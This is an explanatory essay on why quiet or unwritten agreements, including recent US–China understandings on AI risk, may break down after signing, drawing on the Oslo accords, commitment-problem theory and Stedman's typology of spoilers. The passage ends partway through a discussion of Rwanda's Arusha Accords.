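# Why quiet backchannel agreements on AI risk might unravel after signing

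## What is a backchannel agreement, and why might one on AI break down?

A backchannel agreement is a deal that two sides reach in secret, through negotiators authorized by their leaders, alongside or instead of publicly acknowledged talks. The best-known examples come from peacemaking. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the umbrella body of the Palestinian national movement, recognized each other in 1993 after months of hidden talks near Oslo, and South Africa's white-minority government secretly sounded out Nelson Mandela while it still held him in prison. *Back-Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2006) concludes from the Israeli–Palestinian case that secret talks help leaders reach breakthroughs but can damage the peace process that follows.

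Governments and companies have recently begun to reach understandings about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), often orally or with little on paper. The record of peace processes is a useful guide to these understandings only if the two kinds of deal are similar enough. That similarity is hard to judge because people use "backchannel" loosely for almost anything discreet.

### Backchannels, front channels and Track 2

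Henry Kissinger's secret negotiations with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, are a textbook example of a backchannel. Kissinger, then President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, called the arrangement "The Channel". Meanwhile, the State Department and the Soviet Foreign Ministry continued their own negotiations, as Wanis-St. John recounts in *Back Channel Negotiation* (2016).

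The diplomats' talks were the front channel, meaning negotiations that the public knows are taking place, even if they are held in private. Sa'eb Eraqat, a PLO negotiator who worked in both front channels and backchannels, wanted talks kept away from reporters because "the pressure of the media kills the negotiations". He liked backchannels much less, because he thought the Israelis used them to get from one of his colleagues what Eraqat had just refused.

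Track 2 dialogue takes place between non-officials, such as researchers, who cannot commit their governments. Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran private workshops of this kind for many years, in which Israelis and Palestinians could explore what each side might accept. Track 2 talks can be as secret as a backchannel, and they become one once the participants get official authority to make commitments.

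Negotiators can also start talks before they have a mandate. Jacobus Coetsee, South Africa's justice minister, made discreet contact with Mandela in 1985 and met him over the next few years in prisons, hospitals and private homes. He told President P. W. Botha only after he had begun. Botha then authorized the meetings, which made them official secret talks, but insisted on keeping them from the rest of the cabinet for a while.

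The negotiators' mandate affects the kind of deal they reach. Wanis-St. John found that all the Israeli and Palestinian backchannel negotiators between 1993 and 2000 were closer to the top leaders and had more freedom than their front-channel colleagues. Such negotiators can offer concessions that an ordinary diplomat could never get approved, but for the same reason, hardly anyone else at home has agreed to those concessions.

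### What exactly is quiet?

The parties to a deal can keep four things quiet: that they are talking, who is taking part, what the terms are, and whether anyone writes them down. They disclose some of these but not others more often than one might expect.

Before August 1993 the public did not know that Israel and the PLO were meeting in Norway. In 1995 everybody knew that the two sides were negotiating, but they hid who some of the negotiators were. Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, and the PLO chairman, Yasir Arafat, used their own summits as cover for a second team, which moved between cities and hotels for nine months. Around the same time another group in Stockholm drafted a framework for a permanent settlement. After an Israeli opponent of the peace process assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, neither side thought it feasible to reveal the framework's terms.

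The AI understandings at issue are mainly between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026); "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according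 to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). AI companies have made pledges too. Most of these understandings are unsigned and exist as announcements or spoken accounts.

Strictly speaking, then, the Shenzhen understanding is not a backchannel agreement. Staff may have prepared for it in private, but it was public knowledge that the two presidents were meeting. The understanding also has no text. The Oslo talks, by contrast, were secret but led to a written declaration and a signing ceremony hosted by the United States. Findings about the effects of secret talks may therefore apply only partly to Shenzhen. Findings about vague or unwritten terms apply better to Shenzhen than to Oslo.

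### Informal understandings and treaties

An informal understanding is a written or oral commitment that the parties do not make legally binding. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) described such understandings as the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied, and pointed out that one resolved the Cuban missile crisis.

Lipson argues that governments use treaties to make their promises more believable, since no court can force a state to keep its word. By long convention, a government that enters into a treaty stakes the nation's reputation on keeping it. In an informal deal, the promise is less visible and more equivocal, and less reputation is at stake. Governments choose informal deals, he says, because they are quick and quiet, avoid the political obstacles of ratification, and can be modified or even renounced later. Because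 easy exit is part of what the parties wanted, better drafting will not remove it.

Lawyers see less difference between formal and informal agreements than politicians do. Lipson notes that international law treats virtually all commitments between states as binding, whether they are oral or written and whether a head of state or a junior office made them. But this has little practical effect, since the World Court considers only agreements that the parties have registered with the United Nations.

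Oral deals are also weak because they rarely spell out contingencies. Lipson's example is the understanding between the American and Israeli intelligence services, which share information but also spy on each other. The two countries have signed accords to clarify how much spying is normal and how much breaks the deal, beginning with a secret one in 1951, but the limit remained unclear. "Humans should always be involved" is similarly unclear. A person who approves a list of targets drawn up by software is involved, and arguably so is someone who only had the power to stop the strike.

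Guzman finds it puzzling that states often choose non-binding instruments or leave out monitoring and dispute settlement, since both choices make promises less credible and states already have few ways to enforce them. In *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, Verdier attributes the problem to a lack of information. A state that sincerely wants to cooperate cannot tell whether its partner does too or means to exploit it. Formal partners can show good faith by accepting the burden of negotiation and ratification up front, or by making a commitment that will burden them later, but informal partners have skipped these steps.

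If informal deals break more often than treaties, their informality may not be the cause. Governments turn to such deals when they are unsure of the future or when a treaty could not pass at home, and a deal made in those conditions might well have failed in any form.

### The commitment problem

Even a precise deal between sincere parties can break down if they face a commitment problem, where both sides prefer the deal to no deal but neither can be sure the other will keep it later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this idea to explain why states fight even though war is costly and some bargain would nearly always leave both better off.

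He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may still fail to reach a deal to leave each other alone, because neither can credibly promise not to shoot the other in the back. In many repeated dealings, people solve this problem by cooperating for as long as the other side does, but that fails here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

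A shift in power causes the same trouble more slowly, and invented numbers can illustrate Fearon's model of it. Suppose a disputed prize is worth 10 points to a state that holds all of it permanently, and each side loses 1 point by going to war. The two states are evenly matched today, but one will soon have a 90% chance of winning. Splitting the prize evenly forever would give each side 5 points, while a war now would give each an average of 4, so both prefer the split. After the shift, however, the stronger state could expect 8 points from a war and the weaker one 0, so the stronger state will demand the whole prize and the weaker one will give in. Before the shift, the most the rising state can offer is the whole prize for the short time until it becomes strong. If that is worth 1 point, the declining state expects 4 points from fighting now and only 1 from waiting, so it fights.

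Although the states in the model understand each other's motives perfectly, the declining one attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon sees traces of this in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was not worth proposing because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have no reason to keep it. He describes a related problem when states negotiate over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell (2006) later showed that these problems share one basic mechanism. In the model, a rising state can sometimes give away or limit the sources of its new strength, and it may gain by doing so if that prevents an attack.

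The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states racing toward superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. An understanding on AI can also fail in much less dramatic ways. Fearon's argument applies most clearly to promises of restraint. If a lead in AI brings a large gain in power, the side that expects to be ahead cannot easily commit now to holding back later, and its rival knows this. The problem looks milder for a channel for reporting incidents, because a country that cheats gains little beyond avoiding some embarrassment.

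### From talks to implementation

An agreement usually goes through four stages (talks, signing, approval at home and implementation), and it is vulnerable to different things in each.

The main danger during secret talks is exposure. A leak alerts people who want to stop the negotiation, including spoilers, the leaders or groups that act to undermine an agreement. Stephen Stedman, whose account of spoilers is standard in peace research, limits the term to those who use violence, while Wanis-St. John applies it to anyone with a stake in the outcome who works against the deal. When two channels run at once, one side may take its demands to whichever offers more, and negotiators may not know which channel has the leader's backing.

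A signed agreement can hide an unresolved disagreement. In 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, which was supposed to set out how the superpowers would deal with each other. The text was vague and gave the false impression that Washington accepted the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence and on competition in other regions. Alexander George, a scholar of the superpower rivalry whom Lipson cites, called it "a pseudoagreement".

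The next stage is domestic ratification, the approval a deal needs at home, whether by formal vote or by the consent of those who can block it. Leaders who negotiated in secret will have prepared no one for this stage. The US Senate never approved SALT II, the 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. But in March 1981 the State Department under the new president, Ronald Reagan, announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets did the same, so its terms continued as an informal understanding. The administration argued about the policy for another year. Reagan kept criticizing the treaty in public, and by 1984 he was accusing the Soviets of violations, while they made counterclaims. Yet in June 1985 he restated the commitment, though he reserved the right to respond to breaches. The understanding had by then lasted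 four years despite Reagan's dislike of the treaty, which is a reason not to assume that informal understandings collapse at the first quarrel.

The implementation gap is the difference between what an agreement promises and what the parties carry out. Wanis-St. John describes a dilemma that widens this gap after secret talks. Leaders risk losing the trust of the people at home whom they shut out if they carry out the deal, and the trust of the other side if they stall. They can always renegotiate through another backchannel, which is easier than withdrawing troops, so the parties may keep negotiating for years while little changes. He advises implementing the deal early and fast, before opponents have time to organize. The commitment problem also undermines agreements at this stage, because the balance of power shifts over time. In peace processes, an outside actor called a third-party guarantor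 sometimes plays the role of Fearon's sheriff by monitoring an agreement or penalizing breaches.

Two presidents who reach an oral understanding sign nothing and usually don't seek legislative approval at home. They avoid a vote they might lose, but no legislature has consented to the understanding, and the next president inherits little more than a predecessor's memory of a conversation.

### How researchers study failure

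Much of the evidence comes from comparing cases. Wanis-St. John spent eight years studying the Israeli–Palestinian talks, interviewed negotiators from both sides, and compared front channels and backchannels within the same conflict. Because the history, the leaders and the balance of power stay the same, a difference in results probably has something to do with the channel. But researchers can study only the secret talks that somebody later disclosed. He notes that negotiators are willing to admit to backchannels afterwards, though they are presumably less willing to admit to those that came to nothing. His conclusions about why such agreements fail also rest on a single, exceptionally bitter conflict, and he offered them as propositions for others to test in cases such as Northern Ireland.

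Other researchers build datasets from the texts of many peace agreements. They record which provisions each agreement contains and follow the parties for years to see whether peace lasts. With enough agreements, they can estimate how often a given provision goes together with lasting peace, which no single case can show. But these datasets include only written agreements, so the method is least useful for studying oral deals.

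Researchers define failure differently. Statistical studies often use a return to fighting, which is fairly easy to observe, and some measure how many provisions the parties left undone. Wanis-St. John counts failed implementation and renewed conflict, but also tighter constraints on later negotiations and a loss of unity within each side, which are harder to measure. A return to war is a poor measure of failure for an understanding on AI between countries that are not fighting. Either side could stop honoring the understanding without any visible event, and outsiders might not find out for years.

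## Why did the Oslo accords fail after secret talks succeeded?

By most of these measures, the Oslo accords failed. In September 1993 Israel and the PLO signed a Declaration of Principles, which promised Palestinians limited self-government in parts of the West Bank and Gaza, territories Israel had occupied since 1967. The two sides planned to reach a permanent settlement by May 1999 but never did. Israel suspended withdrawals it had already agreed to, and a second Palestinian uprising began in 2000.

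In about eight months of secret talks, Israel and the PLO, enemies that had never formally negotiated before, agreed on a text and recognized each other. It is unclear whether the secrecy that produced the deal also helped to ruin it, or whether almost any deal between them would have failed.

### Why leaders choose secrecy

Leaders have to decide whether to talk to an enemy before they know very much. Wanis-St. John sorts what they don't know into four uncertainties and argues that any one of them can be enough to push leaders into a backchannel.

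He first points out that enemies often refuse to meet until the other side has declared a ceasefire, disarmed or recognized them. A leader who publicly drops such a demand seems to have made a concession before the talks start, but secret talks don't require anyone to drop one. Israeli and PLO officials first made secret contact in 1985 and kept exploring possible terms even in years when Israel outlawed such meetings.

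Leaders also don't know what spoilers, in Wanis-St. John's broad sense of the word, will do. People who haven't heard about the talks can't organize against them, so negotiators may reach an agreement before opponents start a campaign. Some leaders build up their own opponents at home so that they can claim to be unable to concede more. In 2004, for instance, the Greek Cypriot president, Tassos Papadopoulos, urged voters to reject a negotiated plan to reunify Cyprus. This tactic is much less useful when voters don't know about the talks.

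Public demands are usually inflated, and private talks also let negotiators find out which ones are firm. A leader with two channels open can even float a different offer in each and compare the reactions.

The last uncertainty is whether the talks will succeed. Politicians hate being tied to a failure, especially before an election. When the Camp David summit between Israeli and Palestinian leaders broke down in July 2000, it set off a political crisis for Israel's government. A failed meeting has no such effect if it stays secret.

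Wanis-St. John's list explains why leaders go into the room, but not why they get more done there. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, gives four reasons why secret talks are more flexible:

- The negotiators have no audience, so they gain nothing by making speeches to it.
- There are fewer of them. In a large delegation, almost any concession hurts a group that some member represents, and that member objects.
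- The setting is informal, and people who eat and talk together may start to see each other as individuals.
- Proposals usually don't bind anyone, so a negotiator can try out an idea and take it back.

One of his examples comes from a NASA procurement officer. After talks with a contractor deadlocked, the contractor's representative invited his government counterpart out for coffee. They went to the official's office instead and agreed on a figure between their positions.

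Jan Egeland, Norway's deputy foreign minister during the Oslo talks, saw an equally sharp contrast in diplomacy. Pruitt quotes his estimate that the Israelis and Palestinians in the official Washington talks spent almost all their time blaming each other, while those in Norway spent at least 90% of their waking hours negotiating. Egeland helped host the talks in Norway, so he was not a neutral judge. Pruitt also notes that parties lose the freedom to take back a proposal when they make the final deal in the backchannel, as they did at Oslo.

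### How secrecy can weaken the deal it produces

Wanis-St. John describes in five propositions how relying on secret talks can undermine a peace process. Secret talks bring an early breakthrough, but if the parties keep relying on them, each new agreement is harder to carry out and leaves less room for the next. Leaders are then caught between the people they shut out at home and the partner they made promises to. Their opponents get stronger, which makes open talks look even riskier, so the leaders return to secret ones and again neglect to prepare the public. Eventually the secret talks do more harm than good, leading to renewed conflict and deeper splits within each side.

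Secrecy brings back the uncertainties it was meant to manage. Opponents who were surprised by one set of secret talks expect more and start looking for them. A leader who took part personally, because failure would have stayed hidden, is more exposed to criticism when the terms become public. Those terms may well include riskier concessions than a diplomat would have made in open talks.

*Back Channel Diplomacy* (Wanis-St. John, 2002) ties the decline to peace processes that move in steps, from principles to interim accords to a final settlement, with each step harder to implement than the last. Opponents surprised by the first step have time to organize against the second. The argument depends on there being separate steps, because opponents would have little left to block if the parties had to do everything at once.

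Pruitt worries more about who is missing from backchannel talks than about their secrecy. He calls the set of groups involved in a peace negotiation the central coalition. A narrow coalition contains only the doves on both sides, while a broad one also includes moderates and many hawks. Backchannels tend to produce narrow coalitions because few people can take part. Those left out have no stake in the agreement and may work to undo it. The participants may also skip a basic problem that the deal must resolve to survive.

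He thinks a bare majority is often not enough. He recommends using secret contacts to bring more groups in, then reaching the final agreement in the front channel. Northern Ireland's negotiators did roughly that after nine years of backchannel work, compared with ten months for Oslo by his count.

Pruitt's own account of Northern Ireland raises a difficulty with this advice. During those nine years, most of the armed groups came to believe that fighting was not working, so it is hard to tell how much the broad coalition caused the success and how much it was a sign that the hawks were ready to settle. Even ten years of invitations might not have brought Hamas, the Islamist movement that rejected the peace process, into a coalition with Israel's government.

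### Twelve rounds in Norway

Israel had been negotiating openly with Palestinians in Washington since the Madrid peace conference of 1991. The terms agreed at Madrid excluded the PLO, so Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza led the talks. Waage (2005) explains in *Norway's Role in the Middle East Peace Talks* that the talks stalled because these delegates kept returning to Israeli settlements and the illegality of the occupation, which Israel, with American backing, did not want to discuss. Israel and the United States had also hoped the delegates would act independently of the PLO, but they refused.

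The PLO, meanwhile, was weak. Arafat had seemed to support Saddam Hussein after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the PLO had lost its Gulf funding. Peres, Israel's foreign minister, thought this was a good time to get a deal.

On January 20, 1993, two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, met the PLO official Ahmed Qurei and two aides in a small Norwegian town. Yossi Beilin, the deputy foreign minister, was the only Israeli official who knew, and he told Peres and Prime Minister Rabin after the first round. The Norwegians booked the flights and paid the bills. The participants agreed to keep the talks completely secret, to let either side take back anything it offered, and not to dwell on past grievances.

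These arrangements soon proved useful. After Israel deported 415 Hamas activists in December 1992, the Palestinian delegates stayed away from the Washington talks until April. Pruitt points out that the meetings in Norway went on without interruption.

By March the group had a draft that was quite different from the text the two sides signed in September. Under the draft, Israel would withdraw completely from Gaza, and Egypt or an international body would run the territory for a limited period. Palestinians would take over powers in the West Bank step by step. Any dispute the parties couldn't settle would go to binding international arbitration.

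Pruitt counts twelve rounds of talks, and academics represented Israel in the first five. Qurei then threatened to end the talks unless Israel sent officials. In May Uri Savir, the top civil servant in the Israeli foreign ministry, took over. Joel Singer, a lawyer who had spent twenty years with the Israeli army, joined him and wrote a new draft. According to Waage, Singer at once struck out the arbitration clause, the trusteeship for Gaza and a suggestion that East Jerusalem would come under Palestinian self-rule. Under his draft, Israel might have to consult the Palestinians about how to redeploy its troops, but it would not need their agreement. The rule that either side could take back an offer had helped the talks progress in the winter, but it now allowed Israel to take back most of what its academics had offered.

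The Palestinians returned in July with 26 demands, including outside arbitration and an international presence to guarantee the agreement. Israel refused. On July 27, 1993, the Norwegian foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, told Peres about a conversation with Qurei, according to a confidential memo that Norway released in November 2026 and that The Jerusalem Post covered in *Release of hidden Norwegian documents reveals secret Oslo negotiations*. Qurei would not accept Israel's demand for overall control of security, since he took it to mean that Palestinian police would answer to Israel even in self-governing areas. He also told Holst that "the Syrians sponsor the spoilers of the peace process", by which he meant Hezbollah and a Palestinian splinter group. So at least one of the negotiators was already thinking about violent opponents before the two sides reached an agreement.

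Israel broke the deadlock with an all-or-nothing offer to recognize the PLO if it accepted Israel's text. On August 18, Holst sat with Peres in Stockholm and settled the last points by phone with Arafat, who was in Tunis and had to conduct the eight hours of calls in broken English. Two days later, the negotiators initialed the declaration in Oslo in the middle of the night.

The official delegations in Washington had been kept out of the secret talks, but the American government was at least partly informed. *Rød-Larsen's Secret Briefings* (Teige, 2026) cites a memo by Terje Rød-Larsen, the Norwegian researcher who had set up the channel, describing how the Norwegians briefed the US government over a telephone at the US embassy in Oslo. American officials therefore knew more about the talks than the Palestinians who lived in the territories under discussion.

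### What the declaration settled and what it postponed

In the declaration and the letters exchanged with it, Israel and the PLO recognized each other and agreed that Israeli troops would leave parts of Gaza and the West Bank town of Jericho first, and that a Palestinian authority would govern there. A five-year interim period would follow. The parties put off five issues: Palestinian refugees, Jerusalem, Israeli settlements, final borders, and the political status of a future Palestinian state. Separate talks on these would begin on May 4, 1996 and end by May 4, 1999.

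Some of the negotiators favored this order because they expected small, manageable steps to build the trust needed for the larger issues. Most Palestinian leaders in the West Bank and Gaza had long resisted the step-by-step approach and wanted a full Israeli withdrawal instead. The PLO leadership in exile gradually accepted the approach. Wanis-St. John suggests that the PLO may have hoped to replace Egypt and Jordan as the party Israel preferred to deal with.

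Waage argues that the talks produced a timetable that rested entirely on mutual trust. Nothing in the text pointed toward a Palestinian state. Because Israel was so much stronger, progress from one step to the next depended in practice on how Israel judged the Palestinians' conduct.

The leaders also had little support to rely on. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, endorsed the agreement by only a small margin, and Pruitt thinks the government never properly made the case for it to the Israeli public.

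### From the signing to the second uprising

Israel and the PLO went straight back to secret talks because even the first withdrawal needed its own agreement. A drawback of the Norwegian channel appeared almost at once, by the account of the Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour. He recalled to Wanis-St. John that the Israeli army had had no part in the early talks, and that its commanders took a harder line when they joined the negotiations over Gaza and Jericho.

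The Oslo process survived a massacre in early 1994 because the leaders on both sides still wanted it to continue. On February 25, an Israeli settler massacred Palestinian worshippers at a holy site in Hebron, and the PLO suspended all negotiations. Before returning to the talks, Arafat wanted international protection for the city's Palestinians and the removal of settlers who had moved into Hebron. Two Israeli delegations flew to Tunis, and the second persuaded him to discuss Hebron and the withdrawal at the same time. The parties signed an agreement on Hebron on March 31 and one on Gaza and Jericho on May 4. The Israeli army completed its first withdrawal within three weeks.

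Opposition still kept growing. Hamas carried out suicide bombings, and settlers publicly called Rabin a murderer and stepped up their attacks on Palestinian civilians. Militants on each side justified their violence by citing the other's. Savir later admitted that in secret talks "you cannot prepare public opinion in the same way as in open diplomacy".

The next big agreement was the Interim Agreement of September 28, 1995, about four hundred pages long with its maps and annexes. It committed Israel to larger withdrawals and the Palestinians to cooperation against militants. Small secret teams did the groundwork, then delegations of about a hundred people on each side worked on the details. The delegations did not always learn what the small teams had agreed, and Hasan Abu-Libdeh, a Palestinian negotiator, said this made some of his colleagues worry about implementation before anyone had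 signed.

By then the two governments had noticed how little public support they had. They devoted an annex to programs that would bring ordinary Israelis and Palestinians together, and the Israeli government sponsored a peace rally in Tel Aviv. An assassin killed Rabin at that rally on November 4.

Suicide bombings by Hamas and Islamic Jihad intensified. In May 1996, when talks on the five postponed issues were due to begin, Israelis elected Benjamin Netanyahu, whose cabinet opposed the whole process. He suspended and renegotiated withdrawals Israel had already promised, expanded the settlements, and refused to open front-channel talks on a permanent settlement. Even so, his chief negotiator set up a secret channel with Qurei, which laid the groundwork for another agreement, the Wye River Memorandum. President Bill Clinton mediated that agreement, but Netanyahu also failed to implement it.

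Netanyahu's government fell in 1999, the year of the deadline for a final agreement. His successor, Ehud Barak, met Arafat at Camp David in July 2000, but they reached no agreement, and the second uprising followed. Meanwhile, settlements kept growing. Fifteen years after the signing, the number of Israeli settlers had doubled, according to *Postscript to Oslo* (2008).

### Was secrecy to blame?

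Secrecy deserves some of the credit for the breakthrough, but comparing Norway with Washington exaggerates its effect, because the PLO was present only in Norway. Waage thinks the PLO's presence mattered even more than the ground rules, because Arafat could make whatever concessions he liked. Open talks with the PLO might also have worked, but nobody tried them, and an Israeli government would have taken a great political risk by announcing them. Secrecy may have helped mainly by bringing the PLO into the talks.

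The harm caused by secrecy is harder to isolate because it overlaps with the harm caused by exclusion. The Norwegian channel became public at the end of August 1993. From then on anyone could read the declaration, and its opponents, including Hamas, which bombed buses, objected to its terms rather than to the secrecy of the talks. If the same negotiators had reached the same terms in public, they would have faced the same opponents, probably sooner.

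Secrecy plausibly made a difference mainly among people who might have either supported or opposed the accords, such as army officers, wavering legislators and much of the Israeli and Palestinian public. They heard about an enormous change of policy only after it had happened, and leaders had only just begun persuading them when the violence got worse. This was a real drawback of secrecy, but there is little direct evidence of how much it mattered. Wanis-St. John himself says only that backchannels "at least partially" explain the return to violence.

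Postponing the hardest issues probably did more damage. It gave opponents five years to attack an unfinished process and let settlements grow while their future was supposedly still undecided. Secrecy did not cause the postponement, since the public Washington talks had essentially the same mandate to agree on an interim arrangement first and leave the hard issues for later. Secret talks can also deal with hard issues. By October 1995, the Stockholm group, led by Beilin and the PLO's Mahmoud Abbas, had secretly drafted terms on the questions that Oslo postponed.

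Secrecy made it easier to leave out Palestinians from the West Bank. Pruitt argues that they, unlike the exiles who negotiated in Norway, would probably have forced the talks to address the settlement problem. He concedes that such talks would have been harder and longer and might have failed, but he thinks any agreement they reached would have been more likely to last.

That concession matters because comparing only signed agreements is misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that broad, open talks had a 20% chance of producing an agreement, and that such an agreement had a 75% chance of lasting. The chance of a lasting peace would be 15%. If narrow, secret talks had a 90% chance of producing an agreement, but that agreement had only a 20% chance of lasting, the chance of a lasting peace would be 18%. Secret talks would then be slightly more likely to bring a lasting peace, even though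 their agreements would fail much more often.

However, this calculation omits the risk that an agreement will break down and leave the parties worse off than if they had never reached one. Pruitt observes that many Israelis concluded from Oslo that they had tried negotiation and that it didn't work.

Waage attributes the failure mainly to unequal power. The Norwegians took care to treat the delegations alike, down to the same cars and hotel rooms, but they could not change the imbalance of power between the two sides. They had no leverage over Israel and knew that the talks would end if Israel lost interest, so they spent the summer of 1993 persuading the PLO to accept Israel's terms. This explains very well why the arbitration clause and the trusteeship disappeared from the text, but it explains less well when the process failed. Israel stopped withdrawing under a new government, led by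 Netanyahu, but it had been just as dominant in May 1994, when it withdrew from Gaza and Jericho.

The imbalance mattered because the agreement had no arbitrator or third-party guarantor, so the PLO had nowhere to take its complaint when a new prime minister held back the withdrawals. The commitment problem was also severe. Successive Israeli governments had seen the settlements partly as a source of leverage in negotiations, so every year of delay strengthened Israel, which controlled the pace. An outside power might have changed this, but only if it had been willing to penalize breaches. The United States hosted the 1993 signing and mediated at Wye River, but its displeasure was not enough to get the Wye agreement carried out.

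Violence is the remaining explanation. It clearly hurt the process but did not stop it at first. The parties signed their most ambitious agreement after the Hebron massacre and more than a year of bombings. Violence became decisive when an assassin killed Yitzhak Rabin, who was committed to the deal, and voters then elected Benjamin Netanyahu, who was not. The agreement depended on a handful of people staying in power for about six years.

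The accords' main weakness was probably their staged timetable, which had no outside judge. The murder and the election seem to have exposed it. Secrecy made things worse by leaving the leaders with narrow support when they most needed broad support. A more open process might not have produced any accords, and if it had, openness alone probably would not have saved them.

### The backchannels nobody hears about

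Oslo is famous because it succeeded first and failed in public afterwards, but its official records were incomplete for decades. When Norway commissioned Waage to evaluate its role, she found no documents from January to September 1993 in the foreign ministry's folders, as she told Science Norway in *Epstein-friend scrutinised over secret archive* (2026). Many of the papers were in the home of Rød-Larsen and his wife, the diplomat Mona Juul. Norway's national archives put a combined collection of official and private papers online in November 2026, with some items still restricted, according to Nasjonalarkivet's *Arkivene etter Oslo-prosessen*.

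Some secret understandings may have held for years without anyone counting them as successes, so the known cases could make backchannel deals look more fragile than they are. Failed talks are even more likely to leave no trace, which makes backchannels look better at producing deals than they are. No one can say which distortion is larger, so a success or failure rate based on the famous cases is not very reliable.

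### What Oslo predicts for other informal deals

The order in which things went wrong at Oslo is a better guide to how a backchannel agreement might unravel than any failure rate. A small group negotiating in private should reach agreement faster than a large one in public, and the deal will probably seem to work for a while. Trouble should start when someone who wasn't part of the talks has to give something up to carry out the deal. If the leaders have narrow support, have put off the hardest questions, and have no outsider to rule on breaches, the parties will first miss deadlines and ask to reopen the terms, then hold new private talks about old promises. They would openly repudiate the deal late or not at all.

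Informal deals should be more prone to this than Oslo was, because unwritten or nonbinding terms are even easier to reopen. The risk is greatest when a leader is replaced, because the successor did not make the promise and may owe their position to people who opposed the deal.

Pruitt allows that opponents are not a problem when an agreement implements itself. Two leaders who each promise not to do something they personally control don't need an army, a parliament or a public to carry out the promise. A narrow, secret deal of this kind could therefore last as long as both stay in office and still want it.

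## Who tries to wreck an agreement, and when do they succeed?

Few agreements can run on two leaders' personal promises. Most require armies, parties or officials to change what they do, and some of these people would rather the agreement failed. The standard theory of how they try to wreck it comes from Stedman's *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000). Stedman argues that parties to civil wars differ in their aims. He rejects both the view of some earlier scholars that parties break agreements only out of fear, because of the commitment problem, and the view of others that every party wants total power. To illustrate the difference, he asks readers whether, if they were losing a civil war, they would rather surrender to Nelson Mandela or to Mao Zedong.

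Stedman uses the word "spoiler" only for those who use violence, and he thinks they act because they see an emerging peace as a threat to their power, beliefs or interests. By his definition, spoilers exist only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a pact or signed a full agreement. A rebel army can therefore become a spoiler without changing anything it does.

### Who spoilers are and what they want

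Inside spoilers sign an agreement and then fail to carry out important parts of it. They usually act secretly because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them. Stedman notes that they have to comply enough to look sincere, but not so much that they lose the ability to fight. Outside spoilers were excluded from the agreement or stayed out of it, and they tend to use open violence. They assassinate moderates, time massacres to coincide with progress in the talks, and look for allies in the army and police.

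Spoilers also differ in their goals. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as a share of power or security for its followers, though it may be willing to die for it. A total spoiler wants exclusive power and will not change its mind, so any agreement it signs is a tactic. A greedy spoiler wants more when gains require little sacrifice and less when they require a lot.

Opposition to an agreement may come from a group's leader or from its followers. If it comes from the leader, a new leader can change what the group wants. In Stedman's account, a settlement in Zimbabwe became possible only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as head of the government. But if the opposition comes from followers, a leader who wants peace may be afraid to carry out the agreement.

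Stedman wrote mainly for third-party guarantors, which he calls custodians of peace. They can offer a spoiler what it wants (inducement), use persuasion, rewards and penalties to teach it accepted rules of conduct (socialization), or punish and weaken it (coercion). One form of coercion is the "departing train", in which the custodian announces that the process will go ahead with or without the spoiler and then protects those who take part. Another is a threat to withdraw the peacekeepers. He matches the strategies to the types as follows:

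| Type of spoiler | Strategy that fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Inducement, if the other parties can accept the demand | Threats of force may provoke more violence |
| Greedy | Long-term socialization, with penalties for excessive demands | Concessions alone encourage new demands |
| Total | Military defeat or the departing train | Concessions and empty threats make it stronger |

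The outcome depends on correctly identifying which type of party is obstructing the agreement, which is hard because a party that stalls out of fear looks much like one that is preparing for war.

### Rwanda, Mozambique and Cambodia

In August 1993 Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, signed the Arusha Accords with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel force made up mostly of Tutsi exiles. The accords provided for a shared government and a merged army, in which the RPF would supply half the officers and 40% of the other soldiers. The United States and France wanted to include the CDR, a party of Hutu extremists, but the RPF refused, and the accords left it out. According to Stedman, the signatories hoped that United Nations peacekeepers would deal with the extremists. After a recent bad experience in Somalia, the UN sent a smaller force than the parties had agreed on.

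On January 11, 1994, the force's commander, Roméo Dallaire, cabled UN headquarters that a defector had warned of militias trained for genocide, lists of Hutu moderates to assassinate, and a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that the UN would leave. Headquarters ignored Dallaire's request for better equipment. It allowed him to search for weapons only with local authorities, some of whom the defector had implicated.

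Habyarimana kept putting off the new government. Some analysts thought he was an extremist, while others thought the extremists had trapped him. American officials assumed he controlled the extremists, so the UN threatened to withdraw unless the parties carried out the accords. On April 6 he gave in and agreed to install the government. Assassins killed him that night on his way home. The Presidential Guard and the CDR immediately murdered most of the moderate Hutu politicians, along with ten Belgian peacekeepers, and their militias began killing Tutsi across the country. More than 800,000 people died in less than three months.

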